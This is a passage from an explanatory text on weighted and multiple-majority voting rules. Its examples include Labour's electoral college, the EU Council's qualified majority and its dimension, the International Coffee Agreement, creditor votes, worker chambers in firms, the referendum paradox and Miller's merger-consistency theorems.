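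### The British Labour Party's electoral college

From 1981 until 2014, the Labour Party averaged the votes of three groups to choose its leader. Before 1981, only its members of parliament (MPs) could vote. A special conference that year gave 30% of the total vote to MPs, 30% to local parties and 40% to trade unions and other affiliated organisations (Johnston, 2026, *Leadership elections*). From 1993 each group had a third, and the local parties and unions no longer voted in blocks. Instead, party members voted directly, and affiliates had to ballot their members and divide their votes in proportion to the results.

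The importance given to each section decided the first contest. In 1981 Denis Healey beat Tony Benn for the deputy leadership by 50.4% to 49.6%. Benn had about 81% of the local parties' section, 34% of the MPs' and 38% of the affiliates'. If each section had counted for a third, the same votes would have given Benn 51%. The party's executive committee had wanted equal thirds, but the conference chose to give the affiliates 40% and the other two sections 30% each, a split Benn had supported.

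The best-known case is the 2010 leadership election, in which the final two candidates were the brothers David and Ed Miliband. Party members ranked the candidates, and the party added up the three sections' results before eliminating anyone, so the final pair was the same in all three sections. David led in each of the first three rounds. Johnston gives the votes in the fourth round, and the BBC's *Labour leadership results* gives each section's contribution to the total.

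| Section | Votes for David | Votes for Ed | Added to David's total | Added to Ed's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPs and members of the European Parliament | 140 (53.4%) | 122 (46.6%) | 17.81 | 15.52 |
| Party members | 66,814 (54.4%) | 55,992 (45.6%) | 18.14 | 15.20 |
| Members of affiliated organisations | 80,266 (40.2%) | 119,405 (59.8%) | 13.40 | 19.93 |
| Total | | | 49.35% | 50.65% |

Ed Miliband won only one of the three sections, but an average takes account of the size of each win. YouGov's *How Ed Miliband won* (2010) explained that his lead of almost 20 points among affiliates outweighed David Miliband's leads of 9 points among party members and 7 among parliamentarians.

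The 262 parliamentarians had the same total weight as 122,806 party members, so one parliamentarian's vote equalled about 469 members' votes. It also equalled about 762 affiliates' votes. David would have won if six parliamentarians, about 2,400 party members or about 3,900 affiliates had switched to him from Ed.

Ed would have won under any weighting that gave the affiliates more than about 28.6% of the weight and split the rest equally between the other two sections. David would have won a vote of MPs alone or of party members alone. But if the party had counted all the final-round ballots together and equally, Ed would have won with 54.4%. The college gave him a smaller lead than that, though it is often blamed for his victory.

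That equal count has its own flaw, because some people had several ballots. An MP who also belonged to the party and a union could vote in all three sections.

The party also divided each section's third by the votes cast in it, so each section counted in full even though only about 9% of eligible affiliates voted, compared with 72% of party members and nearly all of the parliamentarians. Within each section, the party dropped ballots that listed neither remaining candidate and scaled up the rest. This rescaling made little difference, since Ed would have had 50.6% of the remaining weight instead of 50.7% if every ballot had kept its first-round weight.

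### Why Labour dropped the college

*Leadership Elections and Democracy in the British Labour Party* connects Ed Miliband's trouble convincing his party that he was its legitimate leader with the later change of rules. The immediate cause of the change was a 2013 row over alleged vote-rigging in choosing a parliamentary candidate in Falkirk, according to a news report archived by News Sniffer. Miliband then ordered a review of the party's links with the unions, and in March 2014 a special conference replaced the electoral college with one person, one vote. The Institute for Government notes that this also stops anyone from voting both as a party member and as a trade unionist.

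People had complained mostly about the unions, but MPs lost far more power. Eaton predicted in *How Labour's proposed new leadership election system would work* that the change would greatly reduce MPs' disproportionate power. They had a third of the vote under the college, but would have had less than 0.1% if the 2010 ballots had been counted equally.

MPs kept control over who could stand, and the party raised the share of MPs who had to nominate a candidate from 12.5% to 15%. This safeguard failed at once, in 2015, when some MPs nominated Jeremy Corbyn, a left-winger far from the party's mainstream, just to widen the debate, and he won. Garland writes in *Labour's Experiment in Expanding Party Affiliation* that few people in the party had foreseen the effects of the new rules. Keir Starmer reportedly tried to bring back an electoral college in 2021 but gave up when the unions objected.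 The party instead raised the nomination threshold to 20%.

### Averaging ranks instead of percentages

Some groups average each candidate's position in several counts and ignore the margins. The National Basketball Association (NBA) began choosing the starting players for its All-Star Game this way in 2017. Fans, players and journalists vote separately. If a player comes Fth with the fans, Pth with the other players and Jth with the journalists, the score is

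(2F + P + J) / 4

and the lowest scores win. The fans' vote breaks ties, and the league needed it in the first year, when three Western guards were competing for two places.

| Player | Fans | Players | Journalists | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stephen Curry | 1st | 3rd | 3rd | 2.0 |
| James Harden | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd | 2.0 |
| Russell Westbrook | 3rd | 1st | 1st | 2.0 |

Curry and Harden started the game. Westbrook, who came first with both the players and the journalists, did not.

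Averaging ranks would have reversed the Labour result. David Miliband came first in two sections and second in the other, for an average of 1.33, while Ed's average was 1.67. Ed's 20-point lead among affiliates would have counted for no more than David's 7-point lead among parliamentarians.

Ranks also depend on candidates who have no chance of winning. In the first round, David came second among affiliates with 58,189 votes. If two weaker candidates had overtaken him in that section, without anyone changing their mind about which brother was better, he would have dropped to fourth, his average rank would have risen to 2.0, and Ed would have won. An average of the final-round percentages wouldn't have changed, because it depends only on how people compare the two finalists.

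The Eurovision Song Contest uses points, which reward high ranks more heavily. Each country's jury gives 12 points to its favourite song, 10 to the next and then 8 down to 1, and its public vote uses the same scale. Under the 2026 rules, juries returned to the semi-finals, so both groups have about half the points at every stage. In the 2023 final, Finland beat Sweden by 376 points to 243 with the public, but Sweden won by 340 to 150 with the juries and by 583 to 526 overall. The two groups had about the same number of points to give, but Sweden's 190-point lead over Finland with the juries was larger than Finland's 133-point lead with the public.

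Ranks make most sense when the sizes of the margins mean little. Basketball fans can vote many times, and a popular campaign may produce a huge lead that has little to do with how good a player is. A rank limits what the campaign can achieve, since nobody can do better than first. In the firm, by contrast, the margins are the reason for having weights. Ana owns 70 shares and Ben 15, and ranking them first and second would lose the size of that difference.

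## What if a decision must win several counts at once?

Ana and Ben's motion passed when the firm averaged its counts, because a big lead by shares made up for narrow defeats by pay and by years served. A multiple majority doesn't allow this, since a proposal has to reach the quota in every count. When there are two counts, the rule is called a double majority.

Under this rule Ana and Ben's motion fails. But the opposite motion, backed by Cleo, Dev and Eve, fails too.

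| Motion | By shares | By pay | By years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben's | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.45 | Fails by pay and by years |
| The opposite | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.55 | Fails by shares |

The firm therefore keeps its current policy. Suppose Ana and Ben want to open on Saturdays and the other three don't. The firm stays closed on Saturdays if it is closed now and stays open if it is already open, even though the five people's opinions are the same in both cases.

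Five people can divide into two sides in 16 ways, counting unanimity as one. Ana's side wins all three tallies in nine of the 16, and neither side wins all three in the other seven. A high quota in a single count also favours the status quo, but on every question. A multiple majority with quotas of one half blocks both sides only when the counts disagree or tie, so if the measures give people similar weights, it blocks few decisions that a single majority count would allow.

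With this rule, a group also doesn't have to agree on how important each measure is. If a motion gets more than half of the weight in every tally, it gets more than half in any average of them. If it falls short in one tally, it fails under the average that gives that tally all the importance. A multiple majority therefore passes exactly those motions that would pass no matter how much importance the group gave each tally. People who can't agree whether shares should count twice as much as pay may still accept the rule, although it leads to more deadlocks.

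### States and people in the EU Council

The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states vote on laws, uses a double majority for about 80% of EU legislation. According to the Council's *Qualified majority*, a proposal needs the support of at least 55% of the member states (15 out of 27), and those states must together have at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against.

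Blocking a proposal also requires at least four states to oppose it. If only three do, it passes even if they have more than 35% of the population.

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, put the EU's population at 450.4 million at the start of 2025, including 83.6 million people in Germany, 68.6 million in France and 58.9 million in Italy. Those figures give the following results for three possible votes.

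| Supporters | States | Share of population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 14 most populous states | 14 | 90% | Fails, one state short |
| All except Germany, France, Italy and Malta | 23 | 53% | Fails on population |
| All except Germany, France and Italy | 24 | 53% | Passes, with only three opponents |

The count of states protects small countries, because the 13 smallest can together block a proposal although they have only about 10% of the people. The count by population protects large countries from being outvoted by many small ones. According to Poptcheva and Devaney (2014), the four-state rule exists to make it harder for large states to block proposals together. It can also give a tiny country a decisive vote. Malta has about 0.1% of the EU's population, but its vote alone accounts for the difference between the last two rows.

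Averaging the two measures would give a very different result for the EU's 14 largest states. They are 52% of the states and have 90% of the people, so with equal weights they would score 71% and easily pass a quota of 60%.

Britain's departure in 2020 made the four-state rule more important, because it raised every other country's share of the population. Germany and France together now have almost 34%, so they reach 35% with any third country at least as populous as Austria. Without the rule, those three could block a law that the other 24 supported.

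The thresholds change in some cases. A proposal that doesn't come from the European Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief needs 72% of the states, or 20 of the 27, as well as 65% of the population. When only some countries take part, such as those that use the euro, the percentages are based on those countries alone. Blocking a proposal then takes at least one more country than the minimum needed to exceed 35% of their combined population. Germany and France together exceed 35% of the euro countries' population, so a block there takes three countries instead of four.

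### The Binding Triad

Richard Hudson, a journalist who covered the United Nations for 20 years, wanted the General Assembly to make binding decisions on war and peace. *Binding Triad, Anyone?* (Silva, 1990) reviews his proposal that a resolution should bind every member if it won three counts at once. The countries supporting it would have to make up two thirds of the members voting, have two thirds of the population, and pay two thirds of the UN's regular budget.

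Each count addresses a complaint about one of the others. The Foreign Service Journal (2006) presented the plan as a remedy for an Assembly that some people describe as "one nation, one vote and no power".

No country could block a resolution alone, because none has a third of the total on any count. The United States and China together could block one on the budget count, because they pay 22% and about 20% of the regular budget. China and India could block one on population, because they have about 35% of the world's people. Any 65 of the 193 members could block one on the count of members, even if all 65 were very small.

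Joseph Schwartzberg's average of the same three measures would have taken away much of the small states' voting weight. The Binding Triad would let them keep a blocking vote, which makes the plan easier for them to accept, but resolutions would be much harder to pass. In 2017 Schwartzberg suggested a double majority for cases where the Security Council can't or won't act. The Assembly could then declare a resolution binding if it had the support of two thirds of the members voting and of countries with perhaps half of the world's population. This would drop the budget count, which is the main protection for the countries that pay most of the bills, and they may be the hardest to persuade.

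### Donors and recipients at the Global Environment Facility

The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which pays for environmental projects mostly in developing countries, began in 1991 as a World Bank programme. Developing countries disliked the Bank's practice of giving votes in proportion to capital, and their calls for a more democratic system led to a restructuring in 1994, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 31 May* (2026).

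The result was a compromise between one country, one vote and votes weighted by financial contributions. The facility's 32-member council tries to decide by consensus. If it can't, any council member can demand a formal vote. A proposal then needs the support of 60% of participating countries, and its supporters must together have given 60% of all contributions. GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023) kept this rule, and the chair's summary of the June 2026 assembly (GEF, 2026) records no change to it.

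The Earth Negotiations Bulletin puts the number of countries at 186, so a proposal needs votes from 112 of them. Either the countries that receive grants or donors responsible for more than 40% of the money can therefore block a proposal the other group wants.

The facility counts all contributions since it began. A country that gave generously in the 1990s and has given nothing since keeps credit for every dollar, although its voting weight shrinks as others contribute more. This rewards past generosity, but counting only recent contributions would give donors a stronger reason to keep paying.

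### Exporters and importers of coffee

Each country at the GEF is included in both counts, whereas each member of the International Coffee Agreement is included in only one. The version of the agreement now in force dates from 2007 and runs until February 2028, according to the International Coffee Organization's *Procedures for membership of the International Coffee Agreement 2022* (2025).

The *International Coffee Agreement 2007* (UK government, 2019) gives exporting members 1,000 votes to share and importing members another 1,000. Each member gets five votes, and the rest of each group's votes are divided according to the average volume of coffee each member traded over the previous four years. If the members can't reach a consensus, a decision needs 70% of the votes cast by exporters and 70% of those cast by importers.

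No member may have two thirds or more of its group's votes. This limits the European Union, which votes as one member and accounts for 82% of the importing members' coffee imports. The International Coffee Organization's *Distribution of votes for the calculation of contributions for coffee year 2025/26* (2025) gives it 666 of the group's 1,000 votes, the most it can have. Japan has 99, Russia 83, the United Kingdom 71, Switzerland 54, Norway 15 and Tunisia 12.

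When every importer votes, the EU needs 34 more votes to reach 700. Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom or Switzerland could supply them alone, but Norway and Tunisia together would leave the EU seven votes short. The cap stops the EU from passing anything by itself, though nothing can pass without it. Brazil has a similar veto among the exporters. It has 358 of their votes once members with long-unpaid dues lose theirs, so the others can't reach 70% without it.

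Separate counts stop either side of the market from imposing terms on the other. If the organization averaged the two counts, a proposal backed by every exporter but only 40% of the importers' votes would reach 70% and pass. Under the agreement, if a proposal fails because of three or fewer exporters, or three or fewer importers, the members present can decide by majority to vote again within 48 hours, whereas in the EU Council three opponents can't block a proposal at all.

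A new agreement keeps the separate 70% tests but changes the weights. Half of the votes beyond the basic five will follow the volume of trade and half will follow its value, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *International Coffee Agreement 2022* (2024). That should help countries whose coffee sells for more, such as Colombia, against Vietnam, which mostly sells a cheaper kind. The new rule averages two measures inside each group and then requires a majority in both groups, so a body can use averaging and multiple majorities together. In February 2026 an EU delegate expected the agreement to take effect late that year or early in 2027, according to the International Coffee Organization's *Report on the 11th meeting of the Working Group* (2026). The EU signed it that July.

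### Creditors counted by value and by number

When a company can't pay its debts, most of its creditors may prefer a deal that gives each of them part of what they are owed. The law often lets a large majority bind the rest to such a deal, so that one creditor can't hold out for full payment. Creditors vote in classes, such as banks with security over the company's property or suppliers with no security, and only creditors who vote are counted.

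| Procedure | Support needed by value of debt | Support needed by number of creditors |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter 11 in the United States | At least two thirds | More than half |
| English scheme of arrangement | At least 75% | More than half |
| English restructuring plan, since 2020 | At least 75% | None |

Suppose a company owes $8 million to a bank and $100,000 to each of 20 suppliers, all in the same class. The bank is owed 80% of the debt but is only one of 21 creditors. To pass a deal, it would need the votes of at least ten suppliers in Chapter 11 or an English scheme, but none in a restructuring plan.

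The count by value protects the bank, which has the most to lose, from being outvoted by 20 creditors who together have a fifth of the debt. The count by number protects the suppliers from a deal the bank designed for its own benefit. However, the count by number can let people with very little at stake stop a rescue, and a creditor can try to gain extra votes by splitting one claim among several friends.

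Small creditors keep some protection when the law drops the count by number. A judge must still approve a restructuring plan and can refuse an unfair one. But small creditors then have to pay to make their case in court, when before they could just vote no.

A deal may also need the support of several classes. A multiple majority keeps things as they are when the counts disagree, but a company running out of cash usually can't stay as it is, so the law often provides a way around a deadlock. An English judge can impose a restructuring plan on a class that rejected it if the plan leaves those creditors no worse off than the most likely alternative and if a class with a real financial interest in that alternative approved it. Chapter 11 includes a similar power.

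### Ferreras's two chambers for companies

Isabelle Ferreras, a Belgian sociologist, proposes a double majority for ordinary company decisions. In *Firms as Political Entities* (2017), she argues that workers invest labour in a company as shareholders invest money, and that workers live under its decisions every working day. Investors would elect one chamber and workers another, and top managers would need a majority in both.

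In the five-person firm, Ana's 70 shares would give her control of the investors' chamber. If the workers' chamber gave each person one vote, a motion would need the support of at least three of the five members, including Ana. Ana and Ben's motion would again fail, and so would its opposite.

The two chambers may deadlock. If investors want to close a loss-making factory and the workers refuse, it stays open and keeps losing money. Ferreras replies that managers who need both chambers' approval will look for plans that both can accept, such as a slower closure with retraining. Many countries have long governed themselves with two chambers, but a parliament can usually wait longer than a company can. The plan would need a rule for decisions that can't wait, such as the yearly budget. Letting last year's budget continue would favour whichever side liked it better.

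Another objection is that investors would put less money into companies where workers could block them. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared German companies founded just before and just after a 1994 reform, which ended the requirement that workers choose a third of the board in new companies of certain kinds. The companies with worker directors did not invest less, and they had more capital. This is only partly reassuring, because those workers had a minority of the seats and couldn't block anything. Even in Germany's largest companies, where workers choose half of the board, the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who can break ties.

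Henry Hansmann argued that workers make poor joint owners because they want different things. An engineer near retirement and a young machine operator may disagree about pensions, pay and which site to close. However, Hayden and Bodie pointed out that shareholders disagree too. Elected representatives can also bargain on behalf of people with different interests.

People who favour full worker control also object, because investors could still block anything, including any further move towards democracy. Ferreras treats two chambers as a stage many countries went through before most of their people had full political rights. That comparison gives investors reason to be wary, because in many of those countries the chamber of the privileged later lost most of its power.

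If workers deserve a chamber because a company's decisions affect them, customers, suppliers and neighbours may ask for one too. But an extra count can block a proposal and can never help it pass, so a company with four or five chambers might be unable to change anything important. Ferreras's case therefore depends on workers being more deeply bound by the company's decisions than these other groups. That seems true of most workers, but the difference is less clear when a supplier has only one customer.

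### A double majority that no weights can match

A group that uses several tallies can sometimes replace them with one list of weights and a suitable quota. The firm's triple majority passes exactly the same motions as a single count in which Ana has 5 votes, Ben 3, Cleo 2, Dev 2 and Eve 1, and a motion needs 9 of the 13. No motion can pass without Ana, because the other four have only 8 votes. With Ana in favour, a motion needs 4 more votes, which can come from Ben and any one other member, or from Cleo and Dev.

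The UN Security Council is another example. A resolution needs nine of the 15 members and no vote against from any of the five permanent members. Ley and Merkert (2026) explain in *Determining the dimension of the EU Council voting rule* that a single weighted count gives the same results if nobody abstains. In that count, each permanent member has 10 votes, every other member has 1, and a resolution needs 54. The five permanent members and any four others have exactly 54 votes, but if one permanent member votes against, the other 14 members have at most 50.

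But some double majorities can't be reduced to a single set of weights. Suppose two houses have three members each, {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}, and a proposal needs at least two votes in each house. The groups {a, b, d, e} and {b, c, e, f} both win. Now suppose the first group trades d for the second group's c, so the groups become {a, b, c, e} and {b, d, e, f}.

| Group | Votes in {a, b, c} | Votes in {d, e, f} | Result |
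|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, d, e} | 2 | 2 | Wins |
| {b, c, e, f} | 2 | 2 | Wins |
| {a, b, c, e} | 3 | 1 | Loses |
| {b, d, e, f} | 1 | 3 | Loses |

Suppose some set of weights with a quota q gave these results. Each winning group would weigh at least q, so the two together would weigh at least 2q. Each losing group would weigh less than q, so those two together would weigh less than 2q. But the trade only moved members between groups. Both pairs contain a, c, d and f once and b and e twice, so they must have the same total weight. That total can't be both at least 2q and less than 2q, so no such weights exist.

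In 1992 the mathematicians Alan Taylor and William Zwicker proved that trades like this are the only obstacle to using a single set of weights. Suppose extra support never makes a proposal fail under a yes-or-no rule. A single set of weights can then reproduce the rule if and only if no collection of winning groups can trade members among themselves until they all lose. The collection may include many groups, and the same group more than once.

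The argument above proves half of this, since such a trade rules out any weights. The other half uses the conditions that weights would have to meet: every winning group reaches the quota, and every losing group falls short. If no weights meet all these conditions, a standard theorem about linear inequalities shows that some of them contradict each other when added together. The groups in those conditions make up the trade.

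### How many counts does the EU rule need?

*An upper bound on the dimension of the voting system* (Chen, Cheung and Ng, 2019) defines the dimension of a voting rule as the smallest number of weighted counts such that a proposal passes the rule exactly when it passes all of them. The example with two houses has dimension two. So does the procedure for amending the Canadian constitution, which usually needs seven of the ten provinces, together holding at least half of the population.

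Every rule of this kind has a dimension, because the body could add, for each losing group, a count that requires at least one supporter from outside that group. A proposal backed only by a losing group, or by part of one, would then fail at least one count, and any other proposal would pass them all. This method uses far more counts than necessary. For the EU Council in 2014, it would take more than seven million, even if the body added counts only for the losing groups that would win with any one extra supporter.

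Without the four-state rule, the EU's rule would need two counts, one of states and one of population. The four-state rule gives a proposal another way to pass, and a list of counts that must all be won can't simply include an alternative. A trade between groups of opponents, using the 2025 populations, shows the difficulty.

| States opposed | Number | Share of population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
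| Germany, France, Italy | 3 | 46.9% | Passes |
| Spain, Poland, Romania, Netherlands, Belgium | 5 | 29.9% | Passes |
| Germany, France, Romania, Belgium | 4 | 40.7% | Fails |
| Italy, Spain, Poland, Netherlands | 4 | 36.1% | Fails |

The same eight countries each oppose one of the two proposals that pass and one of the two that fail, while the other 19 support all four. Both pairs therefore have the same total support under any weights. No single count can pass the first pair and reject both proposals in the second, so the EU needs at least two counts to reject the second pair while still passing the first. Counting states doesn't help reject them, since 23 of the 27 support each proposal that fails.

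Mathematicians have used the same idea on a larger scale. They look for losing groups that can't be rejected by the same count, and work out how many counts it takes to reject them all. Kurz and Napel (2015), in *Dimension of the Lisbon voting rules in the EU Council*, proved that the rule needs at least seven counts, a record for a real voting body, and challenged others to find the exact number. They put the upper limit at 13,368. Chen, Cheung and Ng reduced that to 24, and in 2021 Stefan Kober and Stefan Weltge found 15 losing groups that take at least eight counts to reject.

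In November 2026 Ley and Merkert found eight counts that work, which settles the number at eight. One count requires 16 of the 28 member states. The other seven weight most countries by population but change the weights of the six largest, often to zero. In one, Germany and Italy have no weight. The answer applies to the 28 members and their populations in 2014, and could be different now that Britain has left. Ley and Merkert believe eight is the largest known dimension of any rule that a major political institution uses.

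The EU's previous rule, which applied until late 2014, had dimension three. The present rule has a higher dimension because its short exception is hard to express as a list of separate counts, but it is no harder to use. A minister can check it in a minute by counting the states, adding up their populations and seeing whether at least four states are opposed. If the EU published the eight counts instead, almost nobody would understand why a proposal had failed.

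## Can the merged result contradict the separate ones?

Ana and Ben's motion, which Cleo, Dev and Eve oppose, wins the firm's count by shares but loses the counts by pay and by years served. The firm's decision depends on how it merges the three counts.

| Rule | Ana and Ben's motion | The opposite motion |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Passes with 58.3% | Fails with 41.7% |
| Majority of tallies | Fails, with one count out of three | Passes, with two counts out of three |
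| Multiple majority | Fails | Fails |

When the counts disagree, any decision contradicts at least one of them. In this example, averaging the counts contradicts two of them, while following the majority of counts contradicts only one but doesn't account for how large the win by shares was.

The choice between averaging the tallies and taking a majority of them matters less often than this example suggests. The five members can divide in 16 ways, and the two rules favour different sides only in this one.

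### Three counts that act as one

In the firm, a majority of the three counts always gives the same result as the count by years. When the counts by shares and by pay agree, the count by years agrees with them, and when they disagree, the count by years breaks the tie. The firm could therefore stop counting shares and pay without changing any decision.

This happens because Ana has most of the weight by shares, little by pay, and an amount in between by years. As a result, the count by years settles the decision whenever the other two counts disagree. Few people would guess this from the rule, which treats the three measures equally.

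A group can check for the problem by listing every way its members could divide. A group of five has only 16 cases, but a group of 20 has 524,288 and needs a computer. Averaging avoids the problem in the firm because no single count gives the same result as the average in all 16 cases.

### Why averaging can't overturn agreement

Although averaging can go against most of the counts, it can't go against all of them. Suppose there are m tallies T₁, …, Tₘ, each greater than one half, with importances α₁, …, αₘ that are never negative and sum to one. Then

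α₁T₁ + … + αₘTₘ > α₁/2 + … + αₘ/2 = 1/2

so the average is also greater than one half. In the same way, if no tally is greater than one half, the average isn't either. The proof works for any quota, provided that every count uses the same one.

Averaging each member's weights before the vote gives the same total as averaging the separate counts afterward, so a single count with averaged weights can't overturn a result on which the separate counts agree. When some members abstain and the firm divides by the weight cast, the two methods can give different results, but only if the separate counts disagree. If the yes votes outweigh the no votes under every measure, they also outweigh them under any average of the measures.

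### Winning most districts with fewer votes

If a motion only has to win most of the separate counts, it can pass with low average support. A motion that gets 51% in two counts and 0% in the third passes with an average of 34%.

Elections by district can have the same problem, known as the referendum paradox: a candidate wins most of the districts but gets fewer votes than the opponent overall. Feix, Lepelley and colleagues (2002), in *The Probability of Conflicts in a U.S. Presidential Type Election*, calculate how often this should happen with two candidates and districts of equal size. Suppose three districts have n voters each, and n₁, n₂ and n₃ of them vote for candidate A. Then A wins the first two districts but loses the total vote if

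n₁ > n/2, n₂ > n/2 and n₁ + n₂ + n₃ < 3n/2

If every voter in three large districts tosses a fair coin, the probability of the paradox is 16.2%. If A's share of the vote in each district is instead equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, the probability is 12.5%.

The second figure follows from geometry. A's three shares are a point in a cube with sides of length 1. The points that meet the three conditions above form a pyramid in which three edges of length 1/2 meet at right angles, so its volume is (1/2)³/6 = 1/48. Either candidate can win two districts, and any of the three districts can be the one that candidate loses, so there are six such pyramids, with a total volume of 1/8.

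With many districts and a closely divided electorate, the probability rises to about 20%. It is much lower when one candidate is well ahead.

In 2000, George W. Bush won 30 states and the American presidency with 47.9% of the popular vote, against 48.4% for Al Gore. In Britain in 1951, the Conservatives won 321 seats to Labour's 295, although Labour received slightly more votes.

The merged result can contradict the overall vote even when larger districts get more seats. Around the French city of Caen in 2001, left-wing parties won 54.3% of the vote and controlled 13 of the 18 towns. But they lost the biggest towns, which left them with only 26 of the 70 seats on the area's joint council. Lepelley, Merlin and colleagues (2014) found in *Referendum paradox in a federal union with unequal populations* that, with three districts of unequal size, giving seats in proportion to the square root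 of population doesn't always minimize the chance of this paradox.

In an election, the total vote is a natural standard for judging the districts' result, because it counts each person once. The firm has no such standard, because its average depends on how much weight it gives each measure. So a majority of tallies isn't necessarily wrong when it goes against one such average.

### Miller's merger test

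In social choice theory, the study of rules for group decisions, a voting rule is consistent if two electorates that choose the same outcome separately also choose it when combined. The usual definition covers electorates with no members in common. In *Voting in corporations* (2021), the legal scholar Alan Miller extended it to weighted votes in which the same people can belong to both electorates.

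In Miller's model, each shareholder owns a fraction of a company and is for a motion, against it or indifferent. A voting rule turns these holdings and opinions into a pass, a fail or a tie. Suppose two companies are about to merge by exchanging shares, and both sets of shareholders have to vote on a pay plan for the new company's executives. If each set would approve the plan before the merger but the combined shareholders would reject it afterwards, managers could get the result they want by choosing when to hold the vote.

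Merger consistency rules this out. Let x and x′ be two lists of weights for the same people, whose opinions stay the same. If the rule gives the same result with x as with x′, it must also give that result with

λx + (1 − λ)x′

for every λ between 0 and 1. Someone who owns shares in only one of the companies has a weight of zero in the other.

This formula averages two sets of weights. In the firm, x could be the weights by shares and x′ the weights by pay, with λ as the importance of shares. Merger consistency therefore turns the guarantee that averaging gave above into a requirement that any voting rule may or may not meet.

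Miller's other main requirement, reallocation invariance, is that the result must not change when people who agree on a motion move shares among themselves. Otherwise they could gain votes by pooling their shares in a holding company or splitting them among several companies.

Either requirement brings a rule close to one share, one vote. If reallocation doesn't matter, all the supporters' shares can go to one supporter and all the opponents' shares to one opponent without changing the result, so the result depends only on how many shares each side has. Miller proves that a rule has this property exactly when it satisfies reallocation invariance.

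Merger consistency leads to the same conclusion if the rule also ignores people's names. Suppose Ana and Ben support a motion and hold 85 shares between them, while Cleo and Dev oppose it and hold 15. In four hypothetical companies, one supporter holds all 85 shares and one opponent holds all 15, with a different pair in each. All four must get the same result, because they differ only in the owners' names. The firm's real shareholdings are an average of these four, so merger consistency requires the same result for the firm.

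Miller then adds various combinations of further conditions.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Anonymity | Swapping people's names doesn't change the result |
| Unanimity | A motion passes if everyone supports it and fails if everyone opposes it |
| Repurchase invariance | The result stays the same if the company buys back the shares of indifferent holders |
| Cancellation | The result stays the same if a supporter and an opponent with equal holdings both become indifferent |
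| Strategyproofness | Nobody gains by misstating their opinion |
| Neutrality | If everyone reverses their opinion, the result reverses too |
| Positive responsiveness | If a motion is passing or tied and a shareholder becomes more favourable to it, it passes |

Each row of the next table contains two theorems. In the first, a rule belongs to the type in the first column if and only if it satisfies merger consistency and the conditions in the third column. In the second, reallocation invariance replaces merger consistency, and the conditions are those in the fourth column.

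| Type of rule | What decides the result | Added to merger consistency | Added to reallocation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | Yes shares as a fraction of yes and no shares | Anonymity, unanimity, repurchase invariance | Unanimity, repurchase invariance, strategyproofness |
| Difference | Yes shares minus no shares | Anonymity, unanimity, cancellation | Unanimity, cancellation, strategyproofness |
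| Share majority | Which side has more shares | Unanimity, repurchase invariance, cancellation | Unanimity, repurchase invariance, cancellation |
| Share majority, with a tie if the sides are equal | Which side has more shares | Anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness | Neutrality, positive responsiveness |

Ratio and difference rules give different results only when someone is indifferent. Suppose a company has ten shares, with five in favour, two against and three indifferent. A ratio rule that requires 70% of the shares voted for or against passes the motion, since 5/7 is 71%. A difference rule that requires a lead of four shares rejects it, since the lead is only three. If nobody were indifferent, both rules would require seven shares in favour.

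The last row builds on Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that, when each person has one vote, majority rule is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness. Once people own different numbers of shares, these three conditions no longer settle how to weight votes, and the choice between counting people and counting shares depends on a fourth condition. Requiring that the size of a holding not matter leads to one person, one vote, while requiring merger consistency leads to one share, one vote.

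### Rules that fail the test

Suppose Ivo owns 64 of the 100 shares in each of two companies. Jun owns the other 36 in the first, and Kay owns the other 36 in the second. The companies merge on equal terms, and Ivo supports a motion that Jun and Kay oppose.

| Rule | First company | Second company | Merged company |
|---|---|---|---|
| One share, one vote | 64–36, passes | 64–36, passes | 128–72, passes |
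| Square root of shares | 8–6, passes | 8–6, passes | 11.3–12, fails |
| Ceiling of 30% of the shares | 30–30, tie | 30–30, tie | 60–72, fails |
| One person, one vote | 1–1, tie | 1–1, tie | 1–2, fails |

Ivo has 64% of the shares throughout. Under the other three rules, the opponents gain from the merger because two people now hold what one person held in each company before.

Quorum rules can also produce a merged result that contradicts the separate ones. If one company divides evenly and the other has too few interested shareholders for a valid vote, both results count as ties in Miller's model. The merged company may have enough interested shareholders and a clear majority, in which case the motion passes.

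Giving founders extra votes per share satisfies merger consistency but can fail reallocation invariance, because a founder's ally could gain votes for their side by giving the founder shares. Merger consistency only tests whether the merged result contradicts the separate ones, so an unfair rule can satisfy it. One example is a dictator rule, under which the first interested shareholder on a fixed list decides everything.

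Miller also sees no clear principle behind measuring support as a fraction of all eligible shares, although this stops a small minority from deciding for everyone.

The model covers only yes-or-no votes in companies with one class of share, and assumes everyone attends. It doesn't show whether dual-class shares or votes for lenders are a good idea. Merger consistency also doesn't apply if shareholders change their minds because of the merger or sell their shares before it. Miller considers the two main requirements easiest to defend where companies often merge or where setting up a new company is cheap. Both conditions became more common in the late 19th century, when one share, one vote was spreading, but Miller leaves the question of a causal link to historians.

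The case for reallocation invariance mostly disappears when votes are weighted by pay or years served, since nobody can, for example, transfer years of service to a colleague. Merger consistency still matters, because any group that averages several measures is merging electorates in Miller's sense. If the group takes square roots of the averaged weights or caps them, it can reject a motion that every separate count would have passed under the same rule.

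### Three or more options

With three or more options, consistency is much harder to achieve, but some rules, such as scoring rules, satisfy it. A scoring rule gives each option a fixed number of points for its position on each ballot, and the option with the most points wins. Plurality voting gives one point for first place and none for the rest. With three options, the Borda count gives two points for first place, one for second and none for third.

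Scoring rules are consistent because points add up. If A has more points than any other option in each of two districts, A also has the most points when the districts are combined. The same is true in the firm if each ballot's points are multiplied by the voter's weight. If a candidate has the highest score by shares, by pay and by years, that candidate also has the highest score in any average of the three.

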